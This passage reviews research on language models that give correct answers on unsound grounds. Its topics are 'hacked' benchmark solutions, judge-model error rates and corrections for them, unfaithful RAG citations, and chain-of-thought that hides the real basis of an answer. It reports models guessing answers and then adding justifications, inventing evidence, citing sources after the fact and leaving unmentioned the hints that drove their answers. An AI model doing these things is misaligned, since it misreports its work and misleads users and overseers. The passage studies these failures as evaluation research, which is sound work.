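GPT-4.1, which the team deliberately included as a weak comparison, is an outlier with a small sample. If each model attempted about 320 questions, GPT-4.1 got about 32 right, and the panel flagged 14 of those. The 95% interval for that rate is about 28% to 61%. None of the other ten models has a rate above 28.8%. If all eleven models attempted the same number of questions, the panel flagged about 19% of all correct answers.

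The rates on IneqMath are far higher. Solving its problems means finding the best possible constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. A simple example would be to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C can't be more than 2, and trying a few other values suggests that 2 always works. That is enough to answer correctly, but it doesn't prove that the inequality always holds.

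Sheng and colleagues gave 29 models 200 original problems and asked for rigorous steps. Grok 3 mini, a small model from xAI, answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions both reached the right answer and passed every step-by-step judge. Only 12 of its 143 correct answers therefore had sound solutions, a flawed-support rate of 91.6%. OpenAI's o1 answered 62.5% of the problems correctly but only 8.0% with sound solutions, a flawed-support rate of 87.2%.

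Both studies tested GPT-4.1. Its flawed-support rate was 93.8% on IneqMath, more than double the 44.1% that Ren and colleagues report. Some of the difference must come from the questions, because the best constant in an inequality is often easy to guess but hard to prove. The grading rules also contribute, because IneqMath's judges can fail a solution for a single unexplained step, whereas a hack in Ren and colleagues' study has to replace a step that the problem was written to test.

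### Harder questions and newer models

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These figures cover all solutions, right or wrong, so they don't measure how often correct answers rest on flawed support. They also don't quite fit the study's own definition of a hack, which requires a correct answer.

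This makes little difference for the easy problems. The models answered 89.1% of them correctly, so even if every flagged solution had the right answer, the rate among correct answers would be only 2.5%. The gap could be much larger for the harder problems.

The rise also partly reflects which models the team tested. Only leading models attempted the easy problems, while the results for the harder ones include weak models such as GPT-4.1. When only the strongest current version from each family is counted, the rate still rises, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

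Difficulty alone doesn't explain how often solutions are flagged. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rates differ because whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas often required in physics problems.

#### Successive versions of the same model

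The team compared model versions on 289 of the harder problems, judging each family with a single model from outside it. The share of solutions flagged fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 39.1% for GPT-5.2 and 37.0% for GPT-5.4. It also fell for Gemini Pro, from 20.7% for version 2.5 to 14.9% for 3 and 13.4% for 3.1. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 43.2% for 4.6 and 20.4% for 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for 4.8, which was also less accurate than 4.7. The last drop in the GPT and Gemini families is small enough to be chance, but the rise for Claude is not.

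These figures again include wrong answers. In the main results, the panel flagged Claude Opus 4.8 almost twice as often as 4.7 overall, but among correct answers the rates were 23.7% for 4.8 and 21.2% for 4.7, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 had a much lower overall rate than GPT-5.2 but a slightly higher rate among correct answers. In both pairs, the overall change came from solutions with wrong answers.

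A likely reason is that weak models guess when they are stuck, and usually guess wrong. GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to the right answer 7% of the time, compared with about 43% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because a stronger model's shortcuts succeed more often, it can take fewer of them without lowering its flawed-support rate.

#### Later results on IneqMath

The IneqMath leaderboard includes newer models and repeat runs of older ones with a higher length limit. Some of these entries did much better than any model in the original paper's main results. The table shows a selection, with Grok 3 mini included for comparison. The o3 scores come from a repeat run. The last column shows the share of correct answers that failed at least one step-by-step judge.

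| Model | Answer accuracy | Correct and sound | Flawed-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 66.0% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| o3-pro | 68.5% | 46.0% | 32.8% |
| o3 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% | 15.5% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 89.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 91.6% |

Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy on the leaderboard but hardly improves on Grok 3 mini in soundness. The judge that checks for logical gaps passed 14% of Grok 4's solutions and 69% of GPT-5's. The judges grade only the submitted response, so a model that reasons at length but writes up a short solution would fail even if its reasoning was complete. This may explain part of Grok 4's result.

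The length limit also affects the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of the answers right with a limit of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and 68.0% with a limit of 30,000. Its flawed-support rate rose from 14% to 36%, perhaps because it finished only the easier problems under the lower limit.

The newest models on the leaderboard date from August 2025, so it has no results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3.

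### How much of the flagged support is invented

Ren and colleagues sorted the hacks by strategy. For the four models with a published breakdown, guessing a formula or an answer made up 66% to 80% of hacks. These shares are rough, because the judge and the experts agreed on the strategy in fewer than half of the cases they compared. But both strategies usually produce inadequate support. For instance, one model was asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the analysis, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer was right and was openly presented as coming from memory.

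Some of the supporting evidence in the study's responses was invented. One response included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, when the number is 23 × 23 × 1,867. The judge model accepted the claim, but an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

Another case is harder to classify. A model was computing the length of the longest tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. It wrote that a formula "is known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it. If the formula is an established result, the support is merely inadequate, but if the model made it up and it happened to work, the claim that it was known is a confabulation.

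A solution with false steps can also pass the audit, because the panel looks for shortcuts, not errors. The team ran a separate step-by-step checker on 117 correct solutions counted as hack-free, and it flagged 53.0% for local slips. A model did the flagging, so some of the slips may not be real. Still, a low hack rate doesn't imply a low rate of false statements. In physics, the panel found shortcuts behind only about 5% of correct answers from the three strongest models in one of its tests, while Yeadon and colleagues found false statements in 15.6% of the correct physics solutions they reviewed.

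Most failures in IneqMath also involved inadequate support. Averaged across the models in the original paper, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% generalized from a few examples, but only 6.8% had an arithmetic error. The arithmetic judge failed 18 of Grok 3 mini's 200 solutions. Even if all 18 had correct final answers, they would make up only 12.6% of its correct answers, whereas 91.6% of its correct answers failed at least one test. The other judges may have caught other kinds of false claims, so the total share with confabulated support could exceed 12.6%.

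### The cutoff in the small-model study

False steps play a larger part in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, which covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered grade-school word problems from GSM8K, science questions, and questions that require facts from more than one article. Judge models scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed, and 0 if wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

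By this rule, the reasoning was flawed in 50.2% of correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55.2% from Llama-3-8B and 69.3% from Qwen-2.5-7B. The author also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. When the models had no special prompting, 60.3% of the flawed steps were errors of calculation or misapplied facts, 25.2% contained invented information, and 14.3% were invalid inferences.

Averaging the scores makes the verdict depend on how many steps a model divides its work into. One wrong step out of four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one out of five gives 0.8, which passes. The invoice response, with two wrong products and a correct total, would score 0.33. If the model had split the same work into ten steps, with the same two errors, the response would score 0.8 and pass.

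These verdicts depend on the cutoff. At 0.7, the four-step trace with one wrong step would pass, and at 0.9, the five-step trace would fail. The author tried cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, but reports the rates only for 0.8. If many traces have four or five steps, the rates could be very different at other cutoffs.

However, the cutoff can't explain everything. On GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues' human reviewers found a wrong step in only 3.5% of the correct solutions by Qwen and Llama models. The small-model study reports 59.2% for Llama-3-8B and 62.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B on questions from the same set, even though its rule lets some errors pass, unlike the human reviewers' rule. The most likely explanation is that the judge models marked many sound steps as flawed.

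This could have happened because the judge prompt in the paper's appendix has the judge decide whether a step is "fully and correctly supported" by a given context. A true step that relies on general knowledge could fail that test. The problem would probably be worst on questions that draw on several articles, where the rates were highest, reaching 83.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The appendix also lists different judge models from the main text and describes a yes-or-no verdict instead of a three-point scale, so it is unclear which procedure produced the published rates.

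The total of 10,734 traces also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It covers four versions of the prompt, with about 298 traces for each combination of model, question set and prompt version. Only those with correct answers count towards the flawed-support rate.

### Rates that combine right and wrong answers

Some large model-graded studies don't report how often correct answers rest on flawed support. Wang and colleagues' judges found at least one defect in 877 of 1,920 solutions (45.7%) to 2026 AIME problems, but that count includes solutions with wrong answers, which are more likely to have defects.

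The headline figure in *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* is even easier to misread. The study uses ConceptARC, a set of 160 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026, *ConceptARC at Scale*). The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to new grids. The rules cover 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, with ten puzzles for each.

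A model attempted every puzzle three times, for 480 attempts in total. A judge model then read only the reasoning trace and scored whether it showed an understanding of the concept. In 38% of the attempts, this score didn't match whether the answer was correct. But the mismatches include wrong answers with sound reasoning as well as right answers with flawed reasoning.

The figure is therefore compatible with almost any flawed-support rate. It represents about 182 mismatches in 480 attempts. Suppose the model got 240 of those attempts right. The flawed-support rate would be zero if all the mismatches were wrong answers with sound reasoning, and 76% if they were all right answers with flawed reasoning.

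Sound reasoning with a wrong answer is probably common on these puzzles, because one wrong cell can make an otherwise correct grid wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tested newer models on 1,600 similar puzzles, each with ten grids to solve. The most accurate model got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that fails on some of the ten may have found a rule that works only for the others, in which case its correct grids rest on flawed support, or it may have found the right rule and misapplied it. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the model's stated rule with the intended one whenever its grid is correct, as Beger and colleagues did for earlier models in 2025.

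## How grading errors distort the measured rates

Judge models miss some flawed solutions and wrongly flag some sound ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. If flawed support is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases and make the measured rate too high. If it is common, missed cases can make the rate too low. Judges are also less likely to detect a flaw in the reasoning when the final answer is correct.

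A judge's sensitivity is the share of flawed solutions that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that it flags. Researchers estimate both by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of experts.

### Correct answers hide flawed reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judge models their 237 physics solutions, which physicists and AI models had already labelled for errors. Each judge had to identify the first false step in each solution, if there was one, once without the reference answer and once with it. In the second case, the prompt stated that the answer was known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

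When a solution's final answer was wrong, showing graders the correct answer raised the share of errors they detected by an average of 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a correct final answer but a false step, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0). The fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the correct answer helped.

The table gives approximate averages across the eight judges, worked out from the published results.

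| Type of solution | Number | Flagged without the reference answer | Flagged with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Correct answer, false step | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| Correct answer, no false step | 130 | 35% | 24% |

Only the last two rows matter for a flawed-support rate. An average judge without the reference answer would flag about 57 of the 154 correct answers, or 37%, when only 15.6% contain a false step. Judges varied widely, however. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged only 3.9% of the sound ones.

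The reference answer helps with wrong answers because a mismatch means the solution contains an error. A rule that flags every mismatch, without reading any reasoning, would catch 78% of the flawed solutions and never flag a sound one. It scores 88.8% on the study's main measure, which averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, while the judges averaged 79.6% with the reference answer. However, the rule would miss all 24 errors in solutions with correct answers.

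#### Swapping the reference answer

The errors behind wrong answers might be easier to find. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues ran a test with seven of the judges in which they kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the prompt described as correct.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. Judges flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true reference answer, and 38.9 points fewer than when they had none. Strong judges were also affected, including Claude Fable 5, which flagged 83.3% of these solutions without a reference answer and 19.2% with the false one.

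The judges even passed solutions in which they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The judges passed 98 of these solutions (55.4%) when given the false answer as a reference, but only two when given the true one.

The reverse swap paired each of 50 sound solutions with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the judge justified its verdict by citing a nonexistent error in a step before the conclusion.

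When a judge expects fewer errors in a solution because its answer matches the reference, its verdict no longer measures only the reasoning. That expectation is reasonable if the answer is certainly right, but the reference answer may be wrong, as some in Humanity's Last Exam were.

### The same problem without a reference answer

Hiding the reference answer doesn't fully solve this, because a capable judge can often work out the answer itself. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with school and competition mathematics problems that most current models find easy. They started with sound solutions and introduced a flaw in one of four ways while keeping the final answer:

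- They deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information nobody had supplied.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They removed an essential step.
- They had a model replace the solution with a circular argument.

The team checked the results by hand and kept 1,001 flawed solutions. In one, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. The solution correctly gives 40 miles as the distance remaining after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the gap but gave full marks, reasoning that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

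Nine models and 195 US adults graded solutions from 0 to 3. A grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw. The instructions included graded examples, one of which lost points for shuffled steps.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | at least 94.7% |
| Give a sound solution full marks | 83.1% | at least 90.5% |
| Detect a flaw behind a wrong answer | 80.3% | at least 97.4% |
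| Detect a flaw behind a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

On the last task, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. People's scores dropped much less than the models' did when the answer was right, though the best models still detected more flaws than people. The comparison isn't exact because people saw only the easier, grade-school problems. People did little better than chance when a step was missing.

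Training a model specifically to grade reasoning didn't remove the weakness. Such models detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws behind right answers.

Some of the disputed grades are defensible. In the paper's main example, a boy has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution is full of invented principles, but it also says that 20 trucks plus twice as many cars makes 60. That is a valid check, so there is some case for the full marks GPT-6 Astra gave it. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, so these percentages can't be used as a judge's sensitivity in another study.

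#### Changing how the model represents the answer

Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer was causing the mistakes, using four models with downloadable weights. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made a copy of each with the answer raised by one (9 became 10, for example). They recorded the model's internal activity as it read the wrong answer. Then they had the model grade the original solution again, replacing its activity at the position of the right answer with the recorded activity.

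The text still contained the right answer, but the model's internal representation was that of a wrong one. The model's verdict changed from correct to incorrect in 52.2% to 85.6% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text had about the same effect.

The models' verdicts therefore depend heavily on whether the answer seems right. The experiment doesn't show that the models detected the flawed reasoning once the solution was altered. In one published example, the model rejected the altered solution because a coefficient in the final answer was wrong, but still didn't flag the empty argument above it.

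Researchers who validate a judge on a mixture of right and wrong answers will therefore probably overestimate its sensitivity on the right ones.

### Correcting a flagged rate

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. Flagged solutions come from two groups, the flawed ones that the judge catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake:

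flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction requires the sensitivity to be higher than the false-alarm rate, and it becomes unstable when the two are close.

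Even with a good judge, a low measured rate can need a large correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Correcting for errors at these rates leaves a flagged rate of 20% at 20%, but lowers a flagged rate of 5% to about 2%.

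#### A worked example

Ren and colleagues validated their panel of judges against expert labels. The panel flagged 63 of the 103 solutions that experts considered hacks (a sensitivity of 61.2%) and 32 of the 190 they considered sound (a false-alarm rate of 16.8%).

In that sample, the panel flagged 95 of 293 solutions, or 32.4%. The correction gives (32.4 − 16.8) / (61.2 − 16.8), or about 35.1%. This has to equal the experts' rate, 103 of 293, because the error rates come from the same solutions.

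The result is very different for GPT-5.5, where the panel flagged 22.0% of solutions. The correction gives (22.0 − 16.8) / (61.2 − 16.8), or about 12%. If 120 of 1,000 solutions were hacks, the panel would catch about 73 of them and miss 47. It would also flag about 148 of the 880 sound solutions. About two-thirds of the 221 flags, which make up roughly 22% of all solutions, would therefore be false alarms.

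Ren and colleagues argue that all their hack rates are lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms in the validation sample, by 40 to 32. That was true of a sample in which 35% of solutions were hacks. With fewer hacks, there are fewer to miss and more sound solutions to flag by mistake. The two kinds of error balance when the true rate equals:

false-alarm rate / (1 − sensitivity + false-alarm rate)

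For this panel, that is 16.8 / (38.8 + 16.8), or about 30%. The panel undercounts only if the true rate is higher. Most of the flagged rates for individual models were below 30%, so the validation data don't support the claim that they are all lower bounds.

The data also do not prove that the original 22.0% rate for GPT-5.5 is too high. The corrected rate is 12%, with a 95% interval from 0% to about 27%, which includes 22.0%. I calculated this interval with Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty, assuming about 320 solutions.

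### Where the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new solutions as in the validation sample, but that can't be true across all of Ren and colleagues' panel.

| Solutions | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% | −33% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3% | −10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 12% |
| Validation sample | 32.4% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 98% |

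A negative rate is impossible. If the panel had flagged 16.8% of sound solutions on easy problems, it would have flagged about 100 of the 603 solutions even if none were hacks. It flagged about 13, so its false-alarm rate on those problems must have been around 2% or less. The result for GPT-4.1 is possible but hard to believe.

The panel's error rates also differed by subject. The published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of sound solutions in physics, 17% in mathematics and 25% in chemistry. It caught 58% of hacks in physics, 76% in mathematics and 44% in chemistry, so in chemistry it was not much more likely to flag a hack than a sound solution.

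Ren and colleagues present the 2.2% as evidence that the panel doesn't flag solutions indiscriminately. It is good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of how rare shortcuts are on easy problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, points out that a near-zero flagged rate is uninformative if the judge misses most failures. If the panel had no false alarms on the easy problems, a sensitivity of 61% would imply a true rate of 3.6%, and 20% would imply 11%.

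#### Different models

The validation solutions all came from the three judge models. Judges didn't vote on their own solutions, so a solution was flagged only if both other judges flagged it. For the other eight models in the study, all three judges voted and two votes were enough. This two-of-three rule flags every solution that a given pair of judges would both flag, plus some others, so its sensitivity and false-alarm rate should both be higher on the same solutions. The validation didn't measure either rate for this rule.

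Correcting one model's results with a judge's error rates on another model's answers can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with judges that marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 11.5 points behind, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 21.8 points behind.

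#### How the validation sample was chosen

The sample has another problem that could favour Ren and colleagues' claim. They selected solutions partly by an earlier judge's verdict, aiming for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged solutions from each model in each subject. There weren't always enough flagged solutions, so the final sample had 107 flagged and 193 unflagged.

The sample had too many hacks that the earlier judge had caught and too many sound solutions that it had wrongly flagged. The panel used similar instructions and included the same main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it probably tended to flag the same solutions. If so, the panel's sensitivity and false-alarm rate both look higher in the sample than they would in ordinary use.

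The effect could be large. In the sample, the earlier judge had a sensitivity of about 63% and a false-alarm rate of about 21%. Suppose it flagged 20% of solutions in ordinary use, and experts agreed with its flags and passes as often as they did in the sample. Its sensitivity would then be about 43% and its false-alarm rate about 11%, so it would undercount whenever the true rate was above roughly 16%.

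Ren and colleagues' own correction for the earlier judge avoids this problem. They calculated the share of the judge's flags that experts confirmed and the share of passed solutions in which experts found a hack, then applied those shares to the full set of solutions. For the three models in the sample, this raised the hack rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from about 13% to 22% in physics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry.

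This is better evidence of undercounting than the comparison of misses and false alarms, but it applies only to those three models. The method assumes that a fixed share of passed solutions are hacks (14% in mathematics). On the easy mathematics problems, where the panel flagged 0.5% of solutions, it would give an implausible rate of about 14%.

Both corrections also assume that the expert labels are correct, although only one expert labelled each solution. In chemistry, the experts and the earlier judge agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.16), so some of the judge's apparent misses there may be the experts' mistakes. Undercounting is therefore likely for the three models in the sample, but the direction of the error is unknown for the other eight.

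### Labelling a random sample of correct answers

A better design would have experts label a random sample of each model's correct answers, chosen without regard to any judge's verdict. The share the experts reject would estimate the flawed-support rate without requiring the judge's error rates. At least two experts should read each solution. Mixing in some wrong answers, without saying which they are, would stop the experts from assuming that every conclusion is right.

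This needn't require more labels than the 300 Ren and colleagues collected. They used those labels to build and test their judges, and their sample included wrong answers. If the true rate were about 19%, labeling 300 randomly chosen correct answers would measure it to within about 4.4 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of expert labels to correct a judge's verdicts with using them to estimate the rate directly. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, correction can be more precise only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. The panel was right on 61% of hacks and 83% of sound solutions. At a true rate of 35%, its corrected estimate would have roughly four times the variance of an estimate from the same number of expert labels alone.

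Judges can still improve estimates based on expert labels. One method starts with the experts' rate in a random sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of solutions in the full set than in the sample. The method gives the judge little weight if the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the experts'. Fiedler found this the most reliable of the methods he tested, provided each model had its own labelled sample. But it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology, where the judges were poor.

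Comparing models takes more labels, because measuring a rate of 15% to within five percentage points requires about 200 correct answers per model. Even GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in Ren and colleagues' study, probably gave only about 150 correct answers. The eleven models together gave roughly 1,250, so experts could read them all with about four times the effort that went into the 300 labels.

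## Whether models report truthfully how they reached an answer

An expert who reads a model's solution can judge whether the argument is sound, but usually can't tell whether the model used it to reach its answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed. The text is the same and the citation is correct either way, but in the second case the citation misrepresents where the answer came from.

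The example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents found by a search.) Because a response looks the same whether or not the model reports truthfully how it reached the answer, researchers usually have to change the question or the documents and see whether the stated support changes as it should. Rates from such tests range from 0.04% to 57%, but most of them cover wrong answers as well as right ones. The evidence on false reports of work done is mostly individual cases.

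### Citations that follow the wording

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Audits of whether sources exist and support the claim don't test the causal condition. Some systems fail it by design because they write the whole answer before searching for sources to cite, so all their citations could be correct even though none of the sources influenced the answer.

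The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model received real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it.

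Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was unrelated to the question, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original phrase did not reappear in the answer.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which is more than the test can show. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited. A model that had used the right document in the first run could still cite the altered one in the second. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have kept the original citation and added another.

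#### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between the original document and the altered one. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

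The table shows how often this happened when the altered passage was one that the model had received but not cited for that sentence.

| Question set | Citations tested | Moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Together they give 170 out of 1,987, or 8.6%. The paper reports a pooled figure of 10.7%, which these counts don't reproduce. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model had similar rates, from 3.6% to 18.6%.

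All of these rates are far below 57%. The one-citation rule and the scoring probably each explain part of the gap, since Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, not only those in which the phrase reappeared. The models are also very different, and nobody has run Command R+ under the newer rules.

The original experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same document without the added four-word phrase. For the results in the table, that rate is zero almost by definition, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt, and the model's settings made it give the same response to the same prompt every time.

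The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited these passages in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. The rate of 79% to 90% after the change, which counts citations anywhere in the answer, is therefore not strong evidence of unfaithful citation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% is for the same kind of passage. They looked for citations of the specific phrase, so the figure is probably not entirely an artefact, but it is hard to interpret without a control.

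Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable explanation, that the model may have been following its instructions when it cited the altered passage. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. They have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this explanation applies. It seems implausible in the Joker case, where the added words are a broken-off phrase at the end of an unrelated plot summary.

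Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citations depend on this sort of surface matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) replaced parts of the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the components that determine whether it attaches a citation to a short factual answer. They found that whether it does so depends heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in the answer and the document. Larger models may use better cues.

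The two planted-phrase experiments show that a citation can follow a document's wording instead of its content. They don't measure what share of everyday citations are unfaithful, since documents in ordinary use don't have phrases planted in them. Neither experiment was limited to correct answers.

#### Citations that pass through several agents

In a deep research system, some agents search, others take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report, so a citation can become wrong before it reaches the orchestrator. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences in finished reports to the agent that introduced the problem. They used a judge model to compare each agent's output with the material that agent had received.

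In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were claims that its input did not support. In the rest, the input supported the sentence, but the citations didn't show everything the sentence was based on. For example, the orchestrator might have relied on a note with no source or left out a source it needed.

The judge's classification matched the human one for 76% of the 50 sentences that people checked. Comparing texts this way shows which notes could have supplied a sentence, but not whether the orchestrator used them.

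### The same question in reverse

Reasoning is harder to test than citations because there is no document to alter. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested it by asking models pairs of yes-or-no questions that compared the same two things in opposite orders.

One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, arguing that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model answered no again, this time arguing that places on different continents are too far apart for "south of" to mean much. It answered no to the first question in 99% of 200 attempts and to the second in 63%.

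The hemisphere argument is true and settles the first question. But if it had produced the model's answers, the model would usually have answered yes to the second question. A tendency to answer no to questions of this form explains the results better, and the model doesn't mention such a tendency in either response.

The study covered 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

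- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

By this rule, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Models that reason at length before answering had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a larger reasoning budget. On some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it now reasoned longer and invented grounds for a yes or a no. All of these models are now old.

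These are not rates among correct answers, because each unfaithful pair includes a question that the model mostly gets wrong. The support for the wrong answer is often false as well. For example, a model might give a film different release dates in the two responses, which lets it answer yes both times. Someone who saw only the correct response would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. The reasoning would then be faithful but based on unreliable memory. They think this is unlikely to explain everything because the lean towards yes or no was partly detectable in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, though they call this evidence preliminary. The lowest rates are also somewhat uncertain. When the team generated more responses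 for the eight models with those rates, only 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also influence an answer by putting a hint in the prompt, then check whether the model mentions it. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 this way in 2025. In a larger test, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, March 2026) gave misleading hints to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. In one type of hint, a professor favoured the wrong answer.

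The models followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 11.8% of these, neither the reasoning trace nor the final answer mentioned the hint. The final answer left it out in more than half of the cases, so someone who couldn't see the trace would usually have missed the real reason for the answer. The gap between trace and answer was widest for Step-3.5-Flash, where the hint appeared only in the trace in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

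The results also depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to a Claude Sonnet judge, and 82.6% according to a combination of keyword matching and other models. Most of the disagreement was over two types of hint, including the one that appeals to an authority.

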